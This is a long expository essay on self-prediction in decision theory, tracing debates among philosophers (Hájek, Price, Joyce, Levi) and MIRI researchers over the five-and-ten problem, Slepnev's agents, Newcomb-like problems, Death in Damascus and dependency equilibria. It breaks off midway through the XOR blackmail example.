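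Price's reasons were different. He held that an agent has no evidence about her present choice from her own point of view, and that her authority over the choice overrides any prediction. Hájek thinks this is backwards, and argues that if anyone ought to go without a probability, it is the onlookers. The diner remembers what she usually orders, as her friends do, but she can also feel a slight inclination toward the red, which they can't.

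### What follows if the probabilities go

Hájek also argues that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices would extend to other events. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he cannot assign a probability to her worrying. If he believes that his twin will choose as he does, he cannot assign a probability to the twin's choice. The twin prisoner's dilemma has this structure, so the ban would leave its players unable to estimate each other's moves.

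Some theories also rely on agents' probabilities for their own choices. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius described deliberation as a process of revising these probabilities, and the textbook account of correlated equilibrium in game theory assumes that all players know everyone's probabilities of acting, including their own. The ban would also require a diner who was 50% sure in the afternoon that she would choose red to lose that probability when she starts to deliberate and acquire a new one when she stops, though neither change is the usual response to evidence.

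Price's position changed around the time of the conference. Hájek, who thanks the audience there among several others, reports that Price's talk "What Ramsey Got Right" allowed a deliberating agent to have probabilities for her options as long as they are "muted", meaning that they do not guide her decision in the usual way. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, but that is an opponent's description. The conference did lead to an exchange that was recorded in print, though both participants were philosophers.

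Price gave his own account in a paper with Yang Liu, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), whose title plays on Hájek's acronym for the thesis. Liu and Price first argue that gaps in probability are harmless. Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. A constable who reports that she is 75% sure has missed something, but there is no other number for him to report. Real reasoners take time to update, and meanwhile some of their opinions are suspended, along with everything that depends on them. On their view, the same happens during deliberation.

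This answers the complaint about gaps fairly well, but it makes the thesis depend on how an agent works. Liu and Price illustrate this with two imaginary machines that choose at random. One tosses a coin inside itself and can keep estimating how the coin will land. The other has to unplug its processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the toss is over. If people resemble the second machine, they can't predict a choice while making it, but somebody could build an agent that can.

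They therefore add a deeper reason from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather rather than her own mind. Moran held that, similarly, a person asked what she is going to do considers what there is reason to do, and learns the answer by deciding. Suppose a landlady asks a guest whether he will have toast today and then whether he expects to order it. If he takes the first question as a request to decide, the second only repeats it. His phone could predict his breakfast from past orders, but it bears no responsibility for the decision, so on Moran's notion of an agent its forecast isn't part of his deliberation.

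Liu and Price concede that this depends on what one means by "agent", "deliberation" and "credence" (a degree of belief). Someone who counts the man and his phone as one agent can reject the thesis. By the end, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Price allows stored or tentative probabilities and Hájek never claimed that an agent should order red because she is likely to. They still differ on whether a diner can treat her own habits as evidence while she deliberates.

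### Joyce on probabilities that move

Joyce, who spoke shortly before Hájek, had in 2002 published a detailed account of how an agent's probabilities for her own decisions change as she deliberates. Liu and Price quote it at length. In Joyce's account, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on an act as she learns reasons for it, and less confident as she learns reasons against it. If two acts look equally good, she is equally confident of each. She normally stops deliberating when she is certain of one act, and deciding consists in becoming certain.

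With most beliefs this would be wishful thinking, since a person can't make it rain by growing more confident that it will. But Joyce, following David Velleman, held that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so each rise in confidence provides its own support. On his view, a free agent may therefore ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. He also agreed with Levi's side that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

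Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagreed mainly about words. Joyce spoke of a belief about one's decision where Ramsey and Levi would have spoken of a partly formed intention, and both sides deny that ordinary evidence settles it. Joyce commented on a draft, but we can't tell from that whether he accepted their conclusion.

This diagnosis fits ordinary choices better than unstable ones, in which leaning toward an act is a reason against it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a later version of Joyce's procedure, from 2012, handles the case of a traveller who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo when Death has already forecast where he will be. His probabilities settle at 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo, where the extra value of staying in Damascus balances the extra risk of meeting Death there. Here the traveller's probability of staying affects how good staying looks,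 because it is evidence about the forecast. Liu and Price reply in a footnote that Ramsey could accept probabilities that a partial intention has already produced. That may save the diagnosis, but it gives such probabilities a larger role than Spohn's argument allowed.

Evidential theorists have since used the same idea. In an example from *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), deliberation ends when the traveller's probability of fleeing is 0.474, at which point fleeing and staying look equally good.

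### The five-and-ten problem

MIRI's researchers came to self-prediction through work on programs that have access to their own source code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to describing good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. It explains that traditional models put the agent outside its environment, so the agent doesn't need to reason about itself. A program that reasons about a world containing its own code can, at least in principle, prove theorems about what it will do.

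The standard example of what can go wrong is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the program spends some time searching for a proof that taking $5 is better. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, Löb's theorem, the result used to show that two FairBots cooperate, guarantees that the search will succeed if it runs long enough.

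Let S be the statement "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." The program treats a proof of S as a proof that $5 is better.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. In that case the program gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true too, because the program does not take the $10 and a false premise implies anything.
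3. So if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the program's code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. The program can also prove that it gets $10 if it takes the $10. The two statements about the $10 don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the program won't take it. The program needed to work out what would have happened if it had taken the $10, and it can't infer that from a statement that is true merely because it doesn't take the $10. This is why the LessWrong wiki's entry *5 and 10* treats the problem as one about logical counterfactuals.

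The entry also gives an informal version, in which an agent knows that it always takes the largest sum available. It supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must then be the larger sum, and so takes the $5. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* identifies the mistake as inferring an option's value from the supposition that one chose it. Joyce rejected much the same inference when he said that being likely to do something gives a person no reason to do it.

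Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an EDT agent is certain that it will take the $5, its formula for the value of taking the $10 divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. That value is undefined, so the formula can't correct the mistake. Giving every option at least a small probability avoids the division by zero, but the agent still has to estimate correctly the value of an act it almost never performs.

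One proposed repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". The program first searches for a proof that it will not take a given option, and if it finds one, it takes that option. If the formal system proves only truths, no such proof can exist within the range of the search. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that the program could still prove facts linked to its choice. It might prove that it will imagine only the number 5, and that it would have to imagine 10 before choosing 10. Supposing that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. But those two facts together prove that the program won't choose 10, so a long enough first search would have caught the problem. The objection does apply to programs that stop the first search too early, as any real program might.

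### Slepnev's agents made of arithmetic

Slepnev's talk was about a related family of agents. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he set aside human psychology and efficient AI, and asked what the correct decision is for an agent with unlimited computing power. In his models, the agent and its world are two sentences of arithmetic that refer to each other. The diagonal lemma, a technique from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, allows this mutual reference.

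He began with an example in which an agent is offered chocolate for saying yes. The agent says yes if it can prove that doing so leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. The proof is easy, so it says yes. If saying no earns the chocolate instead, the agent says no and again gets chocolate, provided that arithmetic is consistent.

In the second case, the reward is for "no", so the statement "if I say yes, I get chocolate" is true only if the agent doesn't say yes. The agent would therefore say yes only if it had proved that it would say no. It finds no such proof, and says no. The sentence "I say no" is then true, but the agent's own system can't prove it, as with the sentence in Gödel's theorem. So the agent can't predict its choice by proof, even though it knows its own full description.

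For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Slepnev wrote the rules of the game as three equivalences:

```
forecast is "one box"       if and only if   agent takes one box
agent gets the $1,000       if and only if   agent takes two boxes
agent gets the $1,000,000   if and only if   forecast is "one box"
```

The agent works down a list of outcomes from best to worst and takes the first option that provably leads to the outcome it is checking.

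1. If taking one box provably yields $1,001,000, take one box.
2. Otherwise, if taking two boxes provably yields $1,001,000, take two.
3. Otherwise, if taking one box provably yields $1,000,000, take one.
4. Otherwise, continue in the same way with the smaller sums.

The agent stops at line 3 and takes one box. Line 1 would need a spurious proof like the one in the five-and-ten problem, which would hold only because the agent does not take one box. If the agent found such a proof, it would take one box, and arithmetic would have proved something false. Line 2 fails for the same reason. The list is safe because a spurious proof that an option has a high payoff would make the agent take that option, which would make the proven statement false. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious statement is that the option the program rejects has a low payoff, and the program never tests this because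 it never takes that option. An agent that used Slepnev's list there would take the $10.

A causal theorist could accept every line of this proof and still take two boxes. With a perfect predictor, the agent does get the million if it takes one box. But the causal theorist denies that the agent should act on a true "if" statement of this sort, for much the same reason that the statement about the $10 was a bad guide. So the model shows how an agent can reach one-boxing by proof, but it gives no independent reason to one-box.

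Slepnev also treated a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. To get home, a driver must go straight on at the first of two identical intersections and turn off at the second, but he can't remember which one he has reached. In Slepnev's version, he sees a coin toss at each. As in UDT, the driver chooses one rule for both intersections. His best rule is to go straight on after one result and turn off after the other, which gets him home in one of the four equally likely pairs of tosses.

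Slepnev ended with open questions, including what an agent should do when it is uncertain about mathematics, its own description or its own values. He also asked how agents that prove things about one another would bargain or blackmail. In a LessWrong thread, *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, he said his talk to a LessWrong group in Tel Aviv was pretty much the same as the Cambridge one.

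### The other talks with ties to MIRI

MIRI counted at least six talks directly relevant to its research agenda: Slepnev's talk, four by Soares, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Armstrong, and a public lecture on the long-term future of AI that Russell gave at the time of the conference.

Soares's talk, "What is a what if?", dealt with theories of counterfactuals for AI. Two months later a conference in Berlin published a paper he wrote with Fallenstein on the same subject, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). Soares and Fallenstein argue that the standard philosophical accounts can't describe an idealized decision procedure. They examine two ways of reasoning about logical counterfactuals, which they call "counterpossibles". One uses graphs like those in the later FDT papers, and the other uses a search for proofs.

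LaVictoire presented the framework behind FairBot under the title "Decision theory and the logic of provability". Provability logic adds to ordinary logic a symbol for "it is provable that". It is practical because a computer can always work out what is true in it, whereas no general method exists for arithmetic as a whole. *A primer on provability logic* records that two of the FairBot paper's co-authors wrote a program that computed what two such agents do against each other, fast enough to check the paper's examples. Slepnev notes in his slides that his arithmetical agents have an equivalent form in this logic.

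Fallenstein spoke on "Vingean reflection", the subject of a report she and Soares had published in January. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it concerns how an agent that can improve itself should reason about its future versions, which may be far more intelligent. Armstrong spoke on anthropic decision theory, an approach to choices by agents who may have copies and don't know which copy they are.

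Only some of this work addressed the philosophers' question directly. Levi and Price did not object to predictions about one's later choices, so Fallenstein's problem, that the later agent is smarter than the one predicting it, lies outside their thesis. Armstrong's agents are uncertain about who they are, which is closer to one of Hájek's objections. He argued that if someone knows a great deal about an agent's habits and has assigned a probability to its choice, it would be strange for that probability to vanish when she discovers that she is the agent.

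### How far the two questions are the same

Levi's argument about rational choice comes closest to the five-and-ten problem. Both begin with an agent that is sure it will choose well, and this certainty undermines its comparison of the options. Levi's agent can no longer treat bad options as possible, while the program in the five-and-ten problem can prove anything about the option it rejects. Hájek's best reply to Levi was that real agents doubt their own rationality and need time to think. This reply applies less well to Slepnev's agents, which know their full description and face no limits on their reasoning. It works better for programs with limited time, but those programs must rely on estimates instead of proofs, and Slepnev left that case open.

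The remedies are also alike. Levi wanted the agent to assign no probability to its present choice, and the rule of playing chicken prevents the agent from proving what that choice will be. The second condition is weaker, because a program could fail to prove that it will take the $10 and still be 90% sure of it. Hájek and Joyce would accept this, but it would break Levi's rule.

The philosophers' and MIRI researchers' questions lead to different next steps. The philosophers asked which opinions an agent may have about its own act. Joyce supports causal decision theory and Price has defended evidential decision theory, yet by Liu and Price's account they agree that a free agent can disregard evidence about what she is likely to do. So an answer to the philosophers' question need not settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. MIRI's researchers wanted a way to work out what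 would follow from each output of a program, including the outputs it will never give. Banning self-prediction removes one source of wrong answers to that question, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right ones.

Most of the citations are by MIRI researchers to academic philosophers, not the reverse. Soares and Fallenstein's Berlin paper discusses the standard academic accounts, and Yudkowsky and Soares engage closely with Joyce's procedure. Hájek's reference list covers the self-prediction debate from the 1970s on but includes nothing by MIRI, although he had heard its researchers' side of the subject if he stayed for their talks. Neither of Liu and Price's papers cites MIRI or mentions the conference, even though Price had helped to organise it. According to CSER, Liu and Price also presented "Heart of DARCness" at a later Cambridge workshop on AI and decision theory. Philosophers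 did eventually take up MIRI's side of the problem. *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, from the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, cites both FDT papers and examines how the theory handles impossible suppositions, while remarking that its proponents say little about what a decision algorithm is.

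## The Decision Theory and the Future of AI meetings and what followed them

In July 2017, two years after the self-prediction conference, Huw Price, his Cambridge colleague Yang Liu, and Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher of science at LMU Munich, began a series of meetings called Decision Theory and the Future of AI. MIRI had helped to organise the 2015 conference, but it is not listed as a sponsor of the new series, and no speaker gave it as an affiliation. Only a few talks dealt with Newcomb's problem, and some of those addressed whether the right decision theory for a person is also the right one to build into a machine.

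### The series and its sponsors

According to the organisers' website, DECISION-AI, the series grew out of a CSER project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. CSER launched the series jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. A partnership between the two universities also funded joint workshops and research visits, as Hartmann (2019) records in *Academic Report for 2018*. The organisers wanted to use decision theory to help make AI beneficial. They said the first meeting would aim to build a community and identify useful research programmes.

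The series met at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017, in Munich in July 2018, and at the Australian National University in Canberra in August 2019. The organisers planned a fourth meeting at Peking University for August 2020 but cancelled it because of Covid. They wrote in 2021 that they would be back, but in June 2026 DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* listed no meetings after the one planned for Beijing, so the series has probably ended.

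Liu and Price presented "Heart of DARCness" at a smaller Cambridge workshop on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty. CSER dates the workshop to 17 March without giving a year. It was probably held in 2017, since CSER's list of workshops from May 2017 to July 2018 does not include it and the paper came out in 2019. The other speakers were also philosophers. Arif Ahmed spoke on discounting the future, Richard Bradley on deciding with confidence, and Catrin Campbell-Moore on risk avoidance and accuracy.

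### Who spoke, and about what

The programmes give institutions but not departments, so the table sorts speakers by their main field.

| Meeting | Philosophers | Computer scientists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge 2017 (10 speakers) | R.A. Briggs, David Danks, Frederick Eberhardt, Thomas Icard, Reuben Stern, Jiji Zhang | Joseph Halpern, Ramana Kumar, Pedro Ortega | Ulrike Hahn (psychology) |
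| Munich 2018 (11) | Benjamin Eva, Christian List, Aidan Lyon, Wolfgang Spohn | Tina Eliassi-Rad, Tom Everitt, Dominik Janzing, Teresa Scantamburlo | Hans Briegel (physics), Zoe Cremer, Johannes Treutlein |
| Canberra 2019 (9) | David Danks, Branden Fitelson, James Joyce, Anna Mahtani, Johanna Thoma, Annette Zimmermann | Tom Dietterich, Finnian Lattimore, Toby Walsh | none |

Ortega and Everitt worked at Google DeepMind, but nobody listed an organisation devoted to AI safety as an affiliation. There were still some links to MIRI. Dietterich, for example, had been on the programme of MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* in 2016. Halpern, Stern and Joyce had spoken at the 2015 conference, and Alan Hájek, who had also spoken there, helped to organise the Canberra meeting.

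None of the listed talks in 2017 or 2018 was about self-prediction. According to the abstracts on DECISION-AI, three of the ten Cambridge talks were about causal models and three were about agents with limited resources for thinking. Halpern described two ways to represent such limits. One penalizes an agent for the running time of the program it uses to decide, and the other treats the agent as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Under a penalty for computation, giving too much weight to early evidence can be rational. Vladimir Slepnev's 2015 models had assumed unlimited computing power, so the talks on limited resources addressed a case he had left open, though they weren't intended to answer his questions.

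In Munich the organisers looked for connections with quantum information theory, the analysis of social networks, and causal inference. The programme at LCFI also included Eliassi-Rad's "Just Machine Learning", List's talk on representing moral judgments, and Everitt's on aligning the goals of systems that learn from rewards. Two of the eleven talks, Treutlein's and Spohn's, were about problems like Newcomb's.

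The Canberra meeting was by invitation only, and CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* lists the speakers but not the titles of their talks. The host project at ANU, Humanising Machine Intelligence, describes the subject as "the concerns raised by algorithmic decision making". According to MINT Lab's *designing moral machine intelligence*, the same project had held a workshop on morality and machine intelligence a few days earlier, with List and Eliassi-Rad among the speakers. So the series seems to have moved towards ethics, although the evidence for Canberra is thin. Joyce, for instance, was there and could have spoken about causal decision theory.

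### Whether a machine should use its makers' decision theory

At the Cambridge meeting, Briggs argued that CDT and EDT rarely disagree in real life, and that when they do, one can often handle the case by changing other parts of the problem's description instead of choosing between the theories. If Briggs is right, the dispute over FDT has little practical importance, at least for people.

The choice between decision theories may matter more for machines than for people. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, cites Briggs's talk and agrees that the theories probably give the same advice in most situations. But he points out that successful software normally exists in many copies. A programmer can easily set up a prisoner's dilemma between two of them, whereas a person almost never meets an exact replica.

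Kumar's talk, which presented joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, separated two questions. The first is what the norms of instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to achieve a goal, are. The second is which procedures to install in AIs, in institutions and, if possible, in ourselves. Kumar said that CDT and EDT are the most popular answers to the first question and "clearly not good answers" to the second. Given this distinction, a philosopher could hold that taking two boxes is rational and still agree with MIRI that nobody should build a two-boxing AI. But the philosopher could also reply that this was never in dispute, since causal theorists already grant that an irrational disposition can be beneficial.

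Treutlein, then at the Technical University of Berlin, spoke in Munich on how the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines. He is not on Hartmann's list of invited speakers, so he probably applied through the open call in PhilEvents' *CFP*, for which the organisers chose talks from anonymised abstracts. He does not seem to have published the talk. Oesterheld cites it and Kumar's talk when he says that the right theory for an AI might not be the right theory for us. Oesterheld's own reason is that CDT and EDT both advise an agent to rewrite itself to follow a slightly different theory. Even someone convinced of CDT might therefore not want an AI to use it, though they could also leave the rewriting to the AI.

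Richard Ngo discussed FDT by name in Cambridge, but outside the series, at a seminar in the university's engineering department in February 2018. In the abstract, *Decision Theory for AI safety*, Ngo (2018) wrote that FDT had some appealing properties but "remains underspecified".

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Spohn's Munich talk, "From Nash to Dependency Equilibria", had the same title as a paper he published in 2008. Spohn (2007) writes in *Dependency Equilibria* that the idea occurred to him 24 years earlier and that he put it aside, so he had it well before MIRI existed. He wanted to show that two rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once.

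In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player's act is the best reply to what the others do, and the players choose independently. This rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Spohn lets each player treat her own act as evidence about the other's. In a game for two, the value of an act a is then

```
V(a) = Σ  P(b | a) × u(a, b)
```

where b runs over the other player's acts. This is the EDT formula with the other player's act as the state of the world. A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for all the combinations of acts, such that every act with a positive probability has the highest value open to that player. If an act has probability zero, the formula is undefined. Spohn then gives every act a small positive probability and looks at the values as the probabilities approach the equilibrium.

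In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player gets $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates and another $1,000 if she herself defects. Suppose both players almost certainly cooperate, and that if one did defect, the other would almost certainly defect too. Cooperating is then worth nearly $1,000,000 and defecting only a little over $1,000, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

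Joint defection is also an equilibrium. If the players almost certainly defect and their rare lapses are independent, cooperating is worth nearly nothing and defecting about $1,000. There are also equilibria in between, where the players can be unsure what either will do. Cooperating and defecting have equal value when one player's cooperating makes the other exactly 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate than her defecting would.

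Portakal and Windisch (2024) prove that in generic games (roughly, games without special coincidences among the payoffs) every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the new concept adds outcomes without excluding any of the old ones. Two players who both expect defection could accept Spohn's definition and go on defecting. To get cooperation, he has to choose among the equilibria, and he chooses the Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another.

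A causal theorist will object at an earlier step, since neither player's act affects the other's. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn concedes that the equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary ideas about causes. He answers with what he calls reflexive decision theory, in which the agent includes her own decision situation in her causal model. That situation can be a common cause of her act and of something else. Spohn starts with the toxin puzzle, where a person wins a prize for intending to drink something unpleasant tomorrow, whether or not she later drinks it. He uses the theory to justify drinking the toxin, then taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and then cooperating, without supposing that an act influences the past.

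A later paper, *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, considers the obvious reply that a common cause cannot link the two players' acts once they are choosing, because standard causal models treat a choice as an intervention that cuts the act off from its own causes. Spohn avoids this by placing the decision causally before the act, much as FDT's defenders do when they intervene on an algorithm. FDT puts a mathematical function there and needs logical counterfactuals, whereas Spohn needs only ordinary causation but requires the players to share a cause. Two strangers who happened to reason identically might not share one, but FDT would still recommend that they cooperate.

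### The 2021 special issue of *Synthese*

The organisers edited a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, with papers from the meetings and from an open call. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) say in their introduction, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, that decision theory provides the standards for judging and improving decisions. They want it to help with machines that choose what people see in news feeds or advise courts on sentencing and parole. They also think the field is a good place to build the community that AI needs, because it already connects philosophy with economics, psychology and computer science. The introduction doesn't mention Newcomb's problem or the dispute between CDT and its rivals.

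People who had spoken at the meetings wrote or co-wrote three of the seven papers. Zhang and two colleagues examine how to read the probabilities in a causal graph as a person's degrees of belief, and Stern asks what follows for CDT if causes must come before their effects. Everitt and Kumar, with two co-authors, study when a system that learns from rewards has a reason to tamper with its own reward process. Of the other four papers, one is about incomplete preferences, one is about intelligence as data compression, and two, by Oesterheld and Kenny Easwaran, are mainly about Newcomb-like problems.

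None of the seven abstracts mentions FDT or UDT. Easwaran classifies decision theories by where they intervene in the causal structure, which is how FDT differs from CDT. Oesterheld cites several MIRI papers, including an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but analyses only CDT and EDT.

Oesterheld worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin when he submitted the paper. He asks which decision theory an AI will in effect follow if it tries to get the highest score from an overseer, an arrangement Paul Christiano had proposed. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much good it did, using either EDT's conditional probabilities or CDT's "do" probabilities. The agent can also use either theory to predict its score, so its theory may conflict with the overseer's.

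He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent made. The overseer's decision theory then makes no difference, because the money determines the score, and a CDT agent takes two boxes while an EDT agent takes one. In the other version, somebody invests the money where the overseer can't see it, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If p is the probability the overseer assigns, before the agent acts, to box B being full, the scores are as follows.

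| Agent's act | Score from an EDT overseer | Score from a CDT overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take box B only | $900,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In this case, the overseer's decision theory determines how many boxes the agent takes. Even a CDT agent takes one box if the overseer uses EDT, because doing so causes it to get a higher score, and even an EDT agent takes both boxes if the overseer uses CDT.

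After the agent has taken both boxes, a causal theorist who designs the scoring agrees that it probably earned only $1,000, because causal theorists accept ordinary conditional probability as a guide to what has already happened. But if she scores acts by that estimate, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To teach it to take both, she has to give scores that she believes are inaccurate. A designer who wants the overseer's theory to prevail must also have the scores assigned before the overseer sees any results, which may slow the agent's learning.

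Oesterheld considers single decisions by an agent that has finished learning about its world, and he leaves open which theory actual learning systems follow. He also sets aside the choice of whole policies, which UDT requires. His argument comes closest to FDT in a footnote on copies of a program, which notes that one could add Yudkowsky's node for the shared algorithm to the causal graph and count its effects as causal. His results would then carry over directly, though CDT's advice might change.

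## Journal papers by people who took part

Kenny Easwaran's paper in the *Synthese* special issue has an unusually well-documented connection to the meetings. He writes in a note that he developed the idea at MIRI's September 2013 workshop. He then presented the paper at the 2015 Cambridge conference and at two Texas universities later that year. For the other papers discussed here, the evidence is a shared author, a name in the acknowledgements or a citation. This can show that a philosopher knew MIRI's work, but one can only guess how much a particular meeting contributed.

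### Easwaran's points of intervention

Easwaran sorts Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that makes an act evidence about the state of the world. He sorts decision theories by their points of intervention, the places in that structure where an agent imagines making a change when she compares her options.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's character shapes both her act and the predictor's forecast, so there are at least two places where we can imagine a change. Imagining a change in the act alone favours taking both boxes, while imagining a change in her character favours taking one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion comes before both the agent's character and her act, so she should smoke whichever change we imagine.

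Causal decision theory (CDT) places the intervention at the act, while functional decision theory (FDT) places it at the algorithm that produces the act. Easwaran notes that Yudkowsky's version of FDT needs logical counterfactuals because it treats agents as deterministic algorithms. Intervening on a person's character doesn't require them, because the character could have been different.

Easwaran also allows for a pluralist theory, with more than one point of intervention. Taking both boxes could then be the rational act while being a one-boxer is the rational character to have, and both judgments would matter. Much of the dispute between CDT and FDT would then be about which question to ask. Defenders of FDT would resist this, because they intend their theory to cover which act to perform, not just which algorithm to have. Easwaran got the idea for a paper from MIRI's workshop, but it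 is a way of comparing theories and gives FDT no special standing.

Others have since sorted the theories in a similar way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds variables representing the mechanisms behind each event to a causal graph and distinguishes CDT, EDT and FDT by what a follower of each does to the graph.

### Death in Damascus

Ben Levinstein went further than Easwaran and argued for MIRI's theory in print. He and Nate Soares attended the August 2015 workshop, and in May 2017 they presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. In their draft, they acknowledge MIRI's support and describe FDT as the product of "largely unpublished" dialogue among several collaborators. They don't say there when they began working together, so the 2015 workshop is only a reasonable guess.

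The title refers to a problem from Gibbard and Harper. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death, a perfect predictor, knocks on a woman's door in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted where she would be, and he must go there whatever happens. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she dies only if she and Death are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000.

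| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed when she compares the two options, but her estimate of where he is depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. She begins to favor fleeing. But the more she expects to flee, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting in Aleppo, and soon staying looks better.

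Under Joyce's procedure, she keeps revising her probabilities until the two options look equally good. If p is her probability of staying, this happens when $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000 × p − $1, which gives p = 0.5005. Joyce then permits either act. Frank Arntzenius, who proposed a similar procedure, thinks that CDT then determines only what she should believe about her choice. Levinstein and Soares let her toss a mental coin with the matching bias, and stipulate that Death can predict the coin, since otherwise he would not be a perfect predictor. Almost half the time, she therefore pays $1 to go to Aleppo and dies there.

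An FDT agent considers what would happen if her algorithm returned each answer. Death's forecast depends on the same algorithm, so he would be in Damascus if it returned "stay" and in Aleppo if it returned "flee". She dies in both cases, so she stays, because fleeing costs $1. Levinstein and Soares object to paying even that much for an escape that one knows will fail.

### A coin and a mountain

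Levinstein and Soares next use a higher-stakes variant devised by Arif Ahmed. In it, going to Aleppo is free, and for $1 the traveller can buy a coin that lands at random. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. Buyers survive half the time and everyone else dies, so buying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

A CDT agent declines to buy the coin. If p is now her probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p. One of these is always at least $500, and she sees buying the coin as paying $1 to be sent at random to one of the same two cities. FDT and EDT agents value both staying and fleeing at $0, so they buy the coin.

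Causal theorists have a possible reply. Levinstein and Soares allow in a footnote that a different version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, and Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, sketches how. If deliberation ends in a tie, the agent needs some way to break it. She is then really choosing between a method that Death can predict and, for $1, one that he can't. The second is less likely to lead her to Death, so CDT would recommend paying for it.

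Levinstein and Soares's own case, Death on Olympus, closes this gap. The best act in it is causally dominated, meaning another act would turn out better wherever Death is. The traveller can go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

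| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, both cities are better than Olympus, so no standard version of CDT permits climbing it. (Levinstein and Soares know of one possible exception, a nonstandard theory of Wolfgang Spohn's that also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.) A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent looks only at the cells where Death has predicted correctly, which are worth $0, $0 and $500, so she climbs Olympus.

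It is debatable how much this adds to Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is also causally dominated. A causal theorist can reply as usual that a climber who meets Death on Olympus would have lived forever if she had gone anywhere else. One difference is that a two-boxer does not regret her choice when she considers what it reveals about the forecast, while someone who chooses Aleppo immediately wishes she had chosen Damascus. But the climber also wishes she had chosen a city, so all three options are unstable. The case against CDT then depends on the judgment that it is irrational to choose certain death for nothing when $500 is available. Levinstein and Soares expect more people to share that judgment than to agree with them about Newcomb's problem, where they say intuitions are too divided to be decisive.

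### Blackmail, psychopaths and a lesion

EDT gives the same advice as FDT in all these cases, so Levinstein and Soares need a different problem to separate the two. They adapt one from Soares and Fallenstein, whose victim was an AI stock trader that assigned a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the new version, called XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether she does. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of the following is true:

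- She has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and will not pay on receiving the letter.

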